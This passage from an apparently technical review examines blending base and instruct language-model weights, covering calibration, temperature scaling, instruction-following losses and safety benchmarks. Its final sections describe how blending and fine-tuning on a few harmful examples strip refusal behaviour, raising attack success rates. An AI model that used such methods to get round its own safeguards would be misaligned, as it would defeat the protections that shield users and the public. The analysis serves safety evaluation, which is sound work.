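With the measured instruct confidence of 93%, the formula overestimates the blends' confidence by 8 to 12 points. It also predicts that confidence levels off near λ = 1, but measured confidence jumps 13 points in the last step. The last column replaces 93% with 85%, the value obtained by extending the blends' trend to λ = 1, which brings the predictions within 4 points of the measurements. This fits the earlier suspicion that Hu and colleagues ran the instruct model under different conditions from the blends. It could also mean that blending weights lowers confidence more than averaging scores does.

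The check is crude because it uses one typical question to represent 546 different ones and the two models often disagree. A direct test would run both models on every question, average their scores and compare the result with the blend's output. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Flat minima and Bayesian averaging

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it and flat if it rises slowly. They propose that post-training moves a model into a sharp minimum where its predictions are highly confident, while the base model lies in a flatter minimum where its predictions are less confident. Blending would move the weights from the sharp minimum towards the flatter one, and they cite earlier work linking flatter minima to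 better calibration and generalisation.

They don't measure sharpness or the loss along the path between the models, so this remains a conjecture. It is also unclear which loss they mean. Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training minimise different losses, and the base model is not at a minimum of the instruction-tuning loss.

High confidence does not imply a sharp minimum. For a question with two options, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the loss is flatter where the model is more certain. The curvature with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly the weights affect the scores, so someone would have to measure it.

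Hu and colleagues also describe blending as an approximation to Bayesian model averaging. In the Bayesian approach, we treat many settings of the weights as possible, give each a probability based on the training data, and average their predictions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid \text{data})\,d\theta$$

Unlike the Bayesian formula, a blend uses only two settings of the weights, and λ is a number the user picks, not a probability calculated from data. A blend also averages weights rather than predicted probabilities. In *Model soups*, averaging outputs improved calibration but averaging weights did not, which suggests that averaging weights is a poor substitute.

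A looser Bayesian reading makes more sense. Suppose we trust the base model's weights as a starting belief and treat post-training as limited evidence for changing them. For a single weight, we could then minimise

$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_1)^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

where h is the curvature of the post-training loss around the instruct model's weight and α is the strength of our trust in the base model's weight. The solution is a blend with λ = h/(h + α), so an equal blend gives the two models equal trust. This matches the remark by Hu and colleagues that merging regulates the strength of the update. But h differs from weight to weight, so the argument would give each weight its own λ. In the CLIP experiments, penalising the distance from the original weights during training also gave worse results than blending afterwards.

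When the earlier checkpoint is badly calibrated, blending might still help if it works by finding flatter regions, but if it works by averaging scores, confidence should move towards that of the earlier model, whether or not this improves calibration. Yeom and colleagues' self-training results favour score averaging, because most of their blends had an ECE between those of the two parent models.

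### What temperature scaling does

Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, and it needs only one model. Dividing every score by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

$$p_{T,j}=\frac{p_j^{\,1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. The highest-scoring option stays first at every temperature, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. If every question has two options, the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, and so does AUROC. With more options, that ranking can change a little.

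In the first example, applying a temperature of 1.72 to the instruct model gives 78.4%, 10.5%, 5.5% and 5.5%, almost the same as the equal blend. The instruct model gives C and D equal probability, and temperature scaling keeps them equal, but the blend puts C ahead because C is twice as likely as D under the base model. In the second example, the instruct model gives A a higher probability than B, and no temperature can reverse that order.

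We can write the relationship between the two methods more generally by splitting the base model's scores into a shrunken copy of the instruct model's scores and a remainder r:

$$z_0=c\,z_1+r \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_\lambda=\big[(1-\lambda)c+\lambda\big]\,z_1+(1-\lambda)\,r$$

The term in square brackets works like temperature scaling with T = 1/[(1−λ)c + λ]. If r were zero, blending would just be a more laborious way to do temperature scaling. With c = 0.4, an equal blend would then match a temperature of 1.43, and only the base model itself would reach 2.5. Blending can therefore improve on temperature scaling only if the remainder r contains useful information, such as knowledge that the base model expresses better than the instruct model.

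### The case against temperature scaling

Hu and colleagues argue against temperature scaling without testing it. They point out that it can't improve accuracy, which is true by construction, but blending doesn't reliably improve accuracy either.

They also say that temperature scaling needs a labelled validation set for each task, whereas their method needs none. But someone has to choose λ too, and the best value varies. Yeom and colleagues selected values from 0.2 to 0.8 for the six STaR models. A user can avoid labelled data by fixing λ at 0.5, but fixing the temperature at a default value would avoid it too.

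Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested such a fixed temperature at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They also note that in earlier work on gender bias, the RLHF model had scored much like the base model run at a lower temperature. If RLHF does little more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, r is small and one temperature should be enough. However, they call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

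As a rough calculation for Gemma 3 12B, suppose the instruct model is 93% confident on every question and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other options. Lowering its confidence to match its accuracy would take a temperature of about 2.7 on MMLU-Pro and about 9 on GPQA, where it does only slightly better than guessing. This supports the claim that the best temperature depends on the task. A temperature of 2.7 on GPQA would lower confidence to about 57%, still 23 points above accuracy. The equal blend does slightly worse on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.272. But the model's confidence actually varies across questions, so only an experiment can show which method would calibrate it better.

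Fitting the temperature on unrelated data can work much less well. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature on general instructions and responses and tested it on MMLU. They compared it with their own method, which adds a small trained layer that predicts a separate temperature for every token. The table gives the ECE on MMLU:

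| Model | No scaling | One temperature | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

A single temperature fitted on all tokens removed between 9% and 34% of the calibration error. Xie and colleagues explain that answers and facts make up only a small part of ordinary text, so this temperature fits the tokens that matter poorly. Predicting a separate temperature for each token removed 58% to 65%. Like a single temperature, this method can't change which token ranks first, and MMLU accuracy was identical in every column of the results table.

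The per-token figures may slightly overstate the method's performance. The method has a setting that controls how strongly it lowers confidence when the model is wrong, and Xie and colleagues discuss its effect on MMLU and TriviaQA, two of their three test benchmarks. The comparison still shows that a user can recover more than half of the lost calibration without the base model's weights or labels from the target task, but the user must train an extra layer.

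### Blending and temperature scaling together

Yeom and colleagues ran both methods on the same models. They fitted the temperature on 500 held-out questions and measured ECE on the rest. The table gives the results for their STaR models:

| Model | Blending alone | Temperature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.377 | 0.344 | 0.318 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.492 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
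| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.240 | 0.154 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.122 |

Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than blending alone for all six models. Adding blending to temperature scaling lowered the ECE for two models, made no difference for two and raised it slightly for two. For the two that improved, the blend had almost the same ECE as the temperature-scaled model from before self-training (0.315 for Llama 3 3B and 0.074 for Qwen3 1.7B). We would expect this if blending only moved the scores back towards that earlier model.

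Blending had little training to undo in these models, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison with temperature scaling. However, Yeom and colleagues report the blend with the best λ for each model, which favours blending. The paper also describes the temperature fitting inconsistently, as minimising ECE in one appendix and the negative log-likelihood in another.

The remaining errors show a limit of temperature scaling. Confidence here is the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". Raising the temperature moves any confidence above 50% towards 50%, but never below it. The Llama 3 1B model solved only 3.5% of the problems, so no temperature could have brought a confident "yes" close to the model's accuracy.

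Yeom and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3 1.7B, trained with their method EpiCaR, reached an ECE of 0.018 with both blending and temperature scaling, compared with 0.079 with temperature scaling alone. But blending also removed most of this model's ability to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, so the low ECE probably means that it was about 43% confident in nearly every solution and got 43% of them right.

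### Variety in written solutions

Hu and colleagues' remaining objection is that temperature scaling can't improve the quality of open-ended text. They cite their NoveltyBench results, but they didn't test different temperatures on that benchmark, and raising the temperature while a model writes does make its answers more varied. Dang and colleagues compared blending with different temperatures on mathematics problems, mostly using two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

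They trained each model on worked solutions for ten passes through the data and blended the checkpoint from after the first pass with later ones in equal parts. Both checkpoints had therefore already had some supervised fine-tuning, and neither had been through preference training. To test a model, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and measured two quantities. Pass@1 is the probability ρ that a single solution is correct, and Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K solutions is:

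$$\text{Pass@}K=1-(1-\rho)^K$$

During training, Pass@1 kept improving, while Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then fell. To see how this can happen, suppose model X always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, while model Y solves each of them half the time. Both have an average Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts at each problem, X still solves only one, so its average Pass@4 is 50%. Y's is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Further training made the models more like X, in that they gave the same answer almost every time, right or wrong.

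Dang and colleagues express this as a limit on the average Pass@K over all problems:

$$\mathbb E[\text{Pass@}K]\le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb E[1-\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{K/2}$$

The bias here is the average error rate, and the variance measures how much ρ differs from problem to problem. X and Y have the same bias, but X has a variance of 0.25 and Y has none.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the solutions more varied and lowered the variance, but it also raised the bias because more individual solutions were wrong. The equal blend lowered both bias and variance. High temperatures improved Pass@K, but they didn't match the final blend at any point in training. Dang and colleagues also combined high temperatures with min-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens, but Pass@1 still fell.

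A high temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsensical ones, and a long solution gives the model many chances to pick one. If each of 100 steps is correct 99.9% of the time, the whole solution is correct about 90% of the time, but at 99.5% per step this falls to about 61%. The approximation introduced above suggests that blending mainly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely under the earlier checkpoint, which are more often sensible alternatives.

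This is the best evidence that blending does something temperature scaling can't, though Dang and colleagues measured the variety and accuracy of written solutions, not ECE. They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on a general set of reasoning problems and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The loss of variety was milder there and Pass@K never fell, but blending the final checkpoint with one from the third of five training passes still improved both measures. The size of that gain is uncertain because the test had so few problems.

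## What blending costs in instruction-following and reasoning

Dang and colleagues blended two checkpoints that had both trained on worked mathematics solutions, so both had the skill being tested. A base model has had no post-training, so blending it into an instruct model removes some of what the developer deliberately added. Hu and colleagues measured two of these abilities, following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

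They tested instruction-following with IFEval, giving the models no examples to imitate. The scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 541, so a prompt with several instructions probably counts only if the model follows all of them. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 2 points. For mathematics they used the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, showed four solved examples, and counted a solution as right if the final answer matched exactly. These are the scores of the SLERP blends:

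| Model | Test | Base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | IFEval | 19.4% | 47.5% | 67.1% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 16.3% | 43.0% | 52.9% | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | IFEval | 20.3% | 51.9% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MATH | 24.9% | 52.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 29.4% | 51.4% | 58.0% | 56.7% | 71.3% |
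| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 22.6% | 28.7% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 7.8% | 23.7% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 5.9% | 11.5% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 19.9% |

Every blend, by any of the three methods, scores lower than its instruct model on IFEval. On MATH, no blend beats its instruct model by more than 0.6 points, or eight problems. The claim that blends beat both parents therefore holds only for the multiple-choice benchmarks, and not for all of those. An equal blend of Gemma 3 12B scores 4 points higher than the instruct model on MMLU-Pro, but 30 points lower on IFEval and 13 points lower on MATH.

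Hu and colleagues plot IFEval against ECE for the Gemma models and report that increasing λ improves alignment but directly worsens calibration. They write in the abstract that the trade-off is not strict, but they base that claim on accuracy.

A base model's 20% on IFEval can include instructions it satisfied by accident. For example, a model that keeps writing will pass "write at least 400 words".

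### Kept and recovered

To compare the loss with the gain in calibration, we can express the instruction-following that a blend keeps as a share of what post-training added:

$$K(\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{IFEval}_{\lambda}-\mathrm{IFEval}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{IFEval}_{\text{instruct}}-\mathrm{IFEval}_{\text{base}}}$$

For Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.5, this is (47.5 − 19.4)/(77.1 − 19.4), or 49%. The same formula applies to MATH. The last column of the next table shows the share of calibration recovered on MMLU-Pro.

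| Model | λ | IFEval kept | MATH kept | Calibration recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.8 | 83% | 93% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 98% | 98% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 52% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 92% | 97% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9 | 95% | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 52% | 23% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 | 68% | 49% | 57% |
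| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 24% | 40% | 108% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 38% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 48% | 67% | 96% |

If IFEval and ECE both changed in proportion to λ, the share of the IFEval score kept and the share of calibration recovered would always add up to 100%. For the equal blend of Gemma 3 12B they add up to 102%, so it loses about as large a share of its IFEval score as it recovers in calibration. Gemma 3 27B does better at λ = 0.8. It recovers 38% of its calibration and fails 24% of the IFEval prompts, compared with 19% for the instruct model. The linear and DARE-TIES blends at the same λ keep slightly more of the IFEval score, 95% and 94%. Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.9 gains less, recovering a fifth of its calibration with almost no loss on either test.

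Llama has the highest totals in the table, but they are misleading. At λ = 0.9 it recovers nearly all of its calibration but fails 61% of the IFEval prompts, up from 27%, which few people who wanted an instruct model would accept. Qwen2.5 7B also gains calibration only by losing capability. The loss is large on MATH, where its equal blend keeps less than a quarter of the improvement from post-training.

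Even Gemma's favorable trade-offs may be smaller than they look, because ECE jumps suspiciously just before the instruct model. If the endpoint is instead extrapolated from the blends' trend (an ECE of about 0.37 for the 27B model), Gemma 3 27B at λ = 0.8 recovers only 17%, and Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.9 recovers only the 9% already calculated. The kept and recovered shares then add up to between 95% and 109% for all six Gemma blends in the table. An error of 3 points on IFEval changes the share kept by about 5 percentage points, so most of these totals can't be distinguished from 100%, an even trade.

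Temperature scaling avoids these losses if the user applies it only when measuring the model's confidence. The model still generates its answers at the usual temperature, so its IFEval and MATH scores don't change.

The blending method matters more for written solutions than for multiple choice. At λ = 0.9, the DARE-TIES blend of Gemma 3 12B scores 50.6% on MATH, against 55.1% for SLERP and 55.9% for the plain average. The gap is similar for the 4B model, but there is none for the 27B model. The random noise in the DARE-TIES weights probably has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution.

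Amplifying the task vector doesn't improve instruction-following either. When Hu and colleagues extrapolated Gemma 3 12B beyond the instruct model, IFEval fell to 75.4% at λ = 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.3% at 2. MATH fell to 55.1%, 33.9% and 0.6% at the same λ values.

### The jump before the instruct model

For Qwen and Llama, much of the loss happens in the first tenth of the way back from the instruct model. The table gives the gains in points over the last two steps of λ:

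| Model | IFEval, 0.8 to 0.9 | IFEval, 0.9 to instruct | MATH, 0.8 to 0.9 | MATH, 0.9 to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | 14.6 | −0.3 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

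The Gemma models' scores approach those of the instruct models smoothly, and the 12B model's scores at λ = 1.1 continue the same curve. Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score does not improve between λ = 0.8 and 0.9, then rises 15 points in the next step, while Llama's rises 34.

Hu and colleagues don't discuss these jumps, so any explanation is inference. One possible cause is the chat template, which may also explain the jump in ECE. Blends run without it would be at a disadvantage on both IFEval and MATH. Gemma might lose nothing without it if its instruct models follow plain prompts as well as templated ones.

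The stop token is another possible cause. An instruct model ends its answer with a token that marks the end of its turn, while a base model ends a document with a different one. If the software running a blend stops only at the base model's token, the blend may keep writing after it finishes its answer, which would break instructions such as "end your response with this phrase" or "use fewer than 100 words". MATH scores would probably fall less, because the four solved examples set a fixed layout and the scoring program can cut the text after the first solution. This fits Llama, which jumps 34 points on IFEval and 5 on MATH, but not Qwen, whose jumps are about equal on the two tests.

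Stop tokens also can't explain the jump in ECE, because the model generates no text when its confidence is computed from the probabilities of the answer options. More than one thing probably changed between the runs. According to the paper, the code and data will be released, which should show the prompts and stop settings for each run.

If different settings caused Llama's jump, its IFEval share is too low. Extrapolating the blends' last step to λ = 1 gives an IFEval score of about 46%, and the blend at λ = 0.9 keeps 83% relative to that endpoint. The same correction would remove nearly all of the calibration that the blend seems to recover, so Llama's results provide little evidence in either direction about the trade-off between calibration and instruction-following.

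### Two curves for one blend

The other irregularity is the gap between linear and SLERP blends of Qwen2.5 7B on IFEval, which the geometry of the two methods can't explain. The linear scores fall into two groups, and each rises steadily with λ. At λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they rise from 31.1% to 56.9% and are within 3 points of SLERP. At 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, they rise from 23.1% to 36.4% and are 12 to 22 points below SLERP. It looks as if Hu and colleagues ran this series of blends under two different settings.

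The DARE-TIES blends support this reading. They are linear blends with noise added, so a fault in the linear weights should affect them too, yet they stay within about 2 points of SLERP at every λ. The linear blends also score within about 2 points of SLERP on MATH, so the problem appears only in the IFEval runs. Qwen2.5 3B has the same problem at λ = 0.6 and 0.7, where linear blending scores 29.0% and 30.3% against SLERP's 42.5% and 48.4%.

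The stop token seems a more likely cause here than the template, since a missing template would probably lower the MATH scores too. If MergeKit took the stop settings from the base model in some runs and from the instruct model in others, the results would look much like these. Sorting the failures by type of instruction would test this idea. A blend that doesn't stop would fail mostly on instructions that set a maximum length or a required ending, and do well on those that set a minimum length.

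Llama's DARE-TIES scores on IFEval are even stranger. They rise almost linearly from 28.8% at λ = 0.1 to 35.6% at 0.9, although the base model scores 7.8% and the SLERP blend at 0.1 scores 14.4%. Eight of the nine scores don't match a whole number of prompts out of 541, while all the Llama SLERP scores do. The DARE-TIES scores must come from a different calculation, perhaps an average over several runs, so they can't confirm the SLERP results.

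### Behaviour that changes in stages

A sudden change along the line between two models can also be real. Researchers have found one when blending an instruct model with a reasoning or "thinking" model, which has learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They blend the two to keep the reasoning ability while shortening the chain, since every token takes computation. In these blends, λ is the share of the thinking model.

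Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, found that the blended model passes through three distinct stages of behaviour as λ changes. They report that plain interpolation at a well-chosen λ beats more sophisticated merging methods on accuracy and efficiency. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, applied the three-stage pattern to the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. It used λ = 0.6, which it identifies as the start of the third stage, where the model reasons stably. According to the paper, this blend keeps the thinking model's exploratory reasoning and leaves out redundant steps.

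*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) also reports a rapid gain in reasoning performance between λ = 0.6 and 0.7. It proposes that blending approximates picking a checkpoint partway through post-training. On this view, a blend can match the thinking model at lower cost because the thinking model was "over-trained" for the benchmarks, and blending takes it back to about the point where its ability levelled off.

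The larger Gemma models fit this idea fairly well. Gemma 3 27B's IFEval score hardly changes between λ = 0.5 and 0.6, rises from 52% to 76% between 0.6 and 0.8, and then gains only 5 more points up to the instruct model. Its ECE rises steadily throughout, so the best trade-off is just after the steep part, at about λ = 0.8. For Gemma 3 12B, the steep part ends nearer to 0.9. The idea doesn't help with Qwen and Llama, whose scores don't level off before λ = 1.

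The way a model picks tokens plausibly explains why confidence changes smoothly with λ while behaviour changes unevenly. If a model always writes its most probable token, a small change in λ alters the text only where it changes which token is most probable. If we approximate a blend as an average of token scores, each such switch happens at a particular λ, about 0.82 in the earlier example. If many switches that matter for an instruction happen at similar values of λ, the instruction-following score will rise steeply there, even though each probability changes gradually. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Gemma blends.

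Even then, different run settings are the more likely cause of Llama's 34-point jump. A real transition could also explain it, but the transition would have to fall in the last tenth of the line, and all three Qwen models would have to show a similar late jump on two tests.

### Blending with a base model that learned another language

*Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado et al., 2026) provides more evidence on how much instruction-following survives blending. The team wanted instruct models that work well in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish without writing new instruction data. They continued pretraining three base models on about 3.5 billion tokens of text in each language, then merged the results with the ordinary instruct model of the same family.

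Their best setting for plain averaging was a coefficient of 1 for the language model. Taken literally, this would leave no share for the instruct model, so it is probably relative to an equal coefficient for the instruct model. The blend would then be

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{instruct}}+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{language}}$$

where the last term is the change made by the extra pretraining. It halves the effect of post-training, exactly as an equal blend with the base model does.

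Valero and colleagues tested the blends on versions of IFEval in the four languages. They made the Basque version themselves by translating the benchmark with GPT-4o and having native speakers revise it. The table gives the score for each language's own blend, with the instruct model's score in brackets:

| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% (40.2%) | 47.9% (58.7%) | 47.0% (52.0%) | 50.1% (63.8%) |
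| Qwen3 8B | 43.4% (54.1%) | 63.1% (76.0%) | 59.5% (74.6%) | 66.8% (80.7%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% (62.8%) | 65.8% (79.0%) | 66.0% (76.8%) | 71.4% (82.9%) |

Every blend scores below its instruct model on instruction-following, though two of the Basque blends lose almost nothing. The average loss is about 7 points for Llama, 13 for Qwen3 8B and 9 for Qwen3 14B. On multiple-choice tests in the target language, the same blends beat their instruct models. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

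However, an equal blend of Llama 3.1 8B lost 49 points in one study and about 7 in the other. Valero and colleagues used a different test setup, putting five examples before each prompt and scoring each instruction separately instead of requiring a whole prompt to succeed. A model that follows each instruction 80% of the time passes 80% of the instructions but, if its failures are independent, only 64% of prompts with two instructions. Learning the language may also offset some of the damage, especially in Basque. Still, the smaller loss is one more reason to doubt that Llama loses as much as the IFEval scores suggest.

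Valero and colleagues also tried task arithmetic, which adds task vectors to the base model. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that they added both vectors in full, which would leave the post-training undiluted. With Qwen3 8B, task arithmetic scored an average of 72.7% over the four languages, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging and 71.3% for the instruct model. With Llama it scored 45.6%, no better than plaining averaging and 8 points below the instruct model, so diluting the post-training isn't the only way to lose instruction-following.

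IFEval scores were erratic here too. On Llama in Spanish, DARE scored 23.6% and task arithmetic 54.6%, though their averages on the multiple-choice benchmarks were only 1.3 points apart. Valero and colleagues found no clear pattern in which method works best for instruction-following, and they advise checking each pair of models and each language separately. Anyone blending a base and an instruct model should do the same, because the blend can score well on multiple-choice questions even when its written answers are much worse.

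### What IFEval leaves out

IFEval checks only the form of an answer and doesn't score truthfulness, relevance or tone. If a prompt asks for at least 400 words and three mentions of "AI", a rambling response that meets both requirements can pass, while a clear, correct answer of 390 words fails.

A blend could therefore be more or less useful to people than its IFEval score suggests. It might miss exact word counts and still give helpful answers, or it might meet every formal requirement but drift off the subject as a base model does. To find out, someone would have to ask people whether they prefer the blend's responses or the instruct model's. Hu and colleagues don't report such a comparison for any blend. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who blended models from before and after RLHF. However, a reward model or GPT-4 judged the responses instead of people, and the pre-RLHF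 model could already follow instructions.

Neither IFEval study tests multi-turn conversations or tool use. Small losses could matter more there, because mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If a model follows its instructions 95% of the time at each step, it completes ten independent steps without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%.

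## What blending does to safety behaviour

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that blending the base model back in could also weaken an instruct model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and avoiding abusive text. They tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on two benchmarks.

Microsoft Research's *ToxiGen* is a collection of about 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. Hu and colleagues report a ToxiGen score on which higher is safer. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack, so a lower score is safer.

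| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

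On ToxiGen, blending 10% of the base model's weights with 90% of the aligned model's removes about two thirds of Gemma's gain from post-training. The same blend removes all of Qwen's gain and leaves it scoring slightly below its base model. An equal blend of Gemma scores within 0.1 points of its base model.

Hu and colleagues found that blends of base and instruct models were better calibrated than the instruct model and sometimes more accurate, but scored lower on both instruction-following and ToxiGen. These results don't support the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), which cites base-instruct interpolation as a way to improve alignment and calibration at the same time.

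Blending hardly changes WMDP scores, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't release dangerous capabilities much beyond those of the base model. That is fair, but blending had little to release, because Gemma's instruct model already scores as high on WMDP as its base model, and Qwen's scores only slightly lower than its own.

Fifteen of the 18 blends score higher on WMDP than both parent models, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. WMDP has about 3,700 questions, so the standard error of a score is about 0.8 points and the smaller gains could be noise. The larger gains are probably the same effect that makes blends of these two models more accurate on MMLU-Pro, a general improvement at answering exam questions that extends to hazardous ones.

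### What the ToxiGen score probably measures

Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generative toxicity, meaning how often a model writes toxic text. But they ran all their evaluations in the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard open-source testing tool, and its documentation for ToxiGen describes a task in which the model classifies a given statement as hateful or not. They don't say whether they changed the task.

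The scores appear to come from a classification task, where random guessing between two labels would get about 50%. The Gemma base model and the Gemma blends up to λ = 0.5 all score 43.2 or 43.3%. A model would get a constant score like this if it gave every statement the same label and that label were right 43.2% of the time. Always giving the other label would then score 56.8%, and the Gemma blends at 0.8 and 0.9 and all nine Qwen blends are within 3 points of that.

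If so, the Gemma blends switch from nearly always giving one label to nearly always giving the other, and only the instruct models can clearly tell hateful statements from harmless ones. Checking the individual answers would show whether this is right. If it is, the table is very weak evidence of how often a blend itself produces hateful text. The late jump to the instruct model's score may also come partly from different run settings, as with the IFEval jump near λ = 1.

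If the test did measure generated text, the result would be worse for blending, because Gemma's share of unsafe outputs would triple, from 13.6% for the instruct model to 41.8% for the blend at λ = 0.9.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can recognise a hateful sentence and still write one when asked, and it can pick the right answer to a WMDP question but refuse to explain the subject to a user. Hu and colleagues do not report refusal rates for any blend.

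### The safety-floor argument

Hu and colleagues describe the base model as a "safety floor". They argue that blending it with the instruct model adds no new risk to the public because anyone can already download the base model, and that any such blend is inherently at least as safe as the base model alone.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the paper's table contradicts it. All nine Qwen blends score below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and 15 of the 18 blends score above their base model on WMDP. These differences are small and some are probably chance, so they show that "inherently" is wrong but not that the blends are meaningfully more dangerous. Blends can be more accurate than both parents, so their other properties need not stay between the parents' values either.

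A blend could also be more dangerous than both parents even if its refusal rate were between theirs. To help with a harmful request, a model has to be able to do what the user asks and also has to be willing. Suppose that the base, blended and instruct models can carry out 20%, 50% and 80% of requests, roughly in line with Gemma 3 12B's IFEval scores at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The refusal rates in this table are invented:

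| Model | Able to do the task | Refuses if harmful | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Blend | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Instruct | 80% | 98% | 1.6% |

The base model is a poor assistant, so it is also bad at fulfilling harmful requests. Blending in the instruct model recovers some usefulness. If refusals recover more slowly than usefulness, the blend fulfils more harmful requests than either parent model.

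When a base model and its aligned version are both already public, publishing a blend of them adds little to what a determined person could do, because there are other ways to get an open instruct model without safeguards. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on only ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful prompts it complied with from about 0.2% to 85%.

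This reasoning fails if the developer never released the base model, because the public then has no baseline for comparison. It also doesn't help a company decide whether to replace the instruct model in its product with a blend. The company should compare the blend with the instruct model, since its users would otherwise be talking to that, and the blends do much worse on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues caution that anyone using a blend should first test its safety comprehensively.

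### Refusals between a base model and its aligned version

Peng and colleagues measured refusals in blends of Llama 2 7B and its aligned chat version. They divided the line between the two models into 20 steps and gave each blend 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, and detected refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases.

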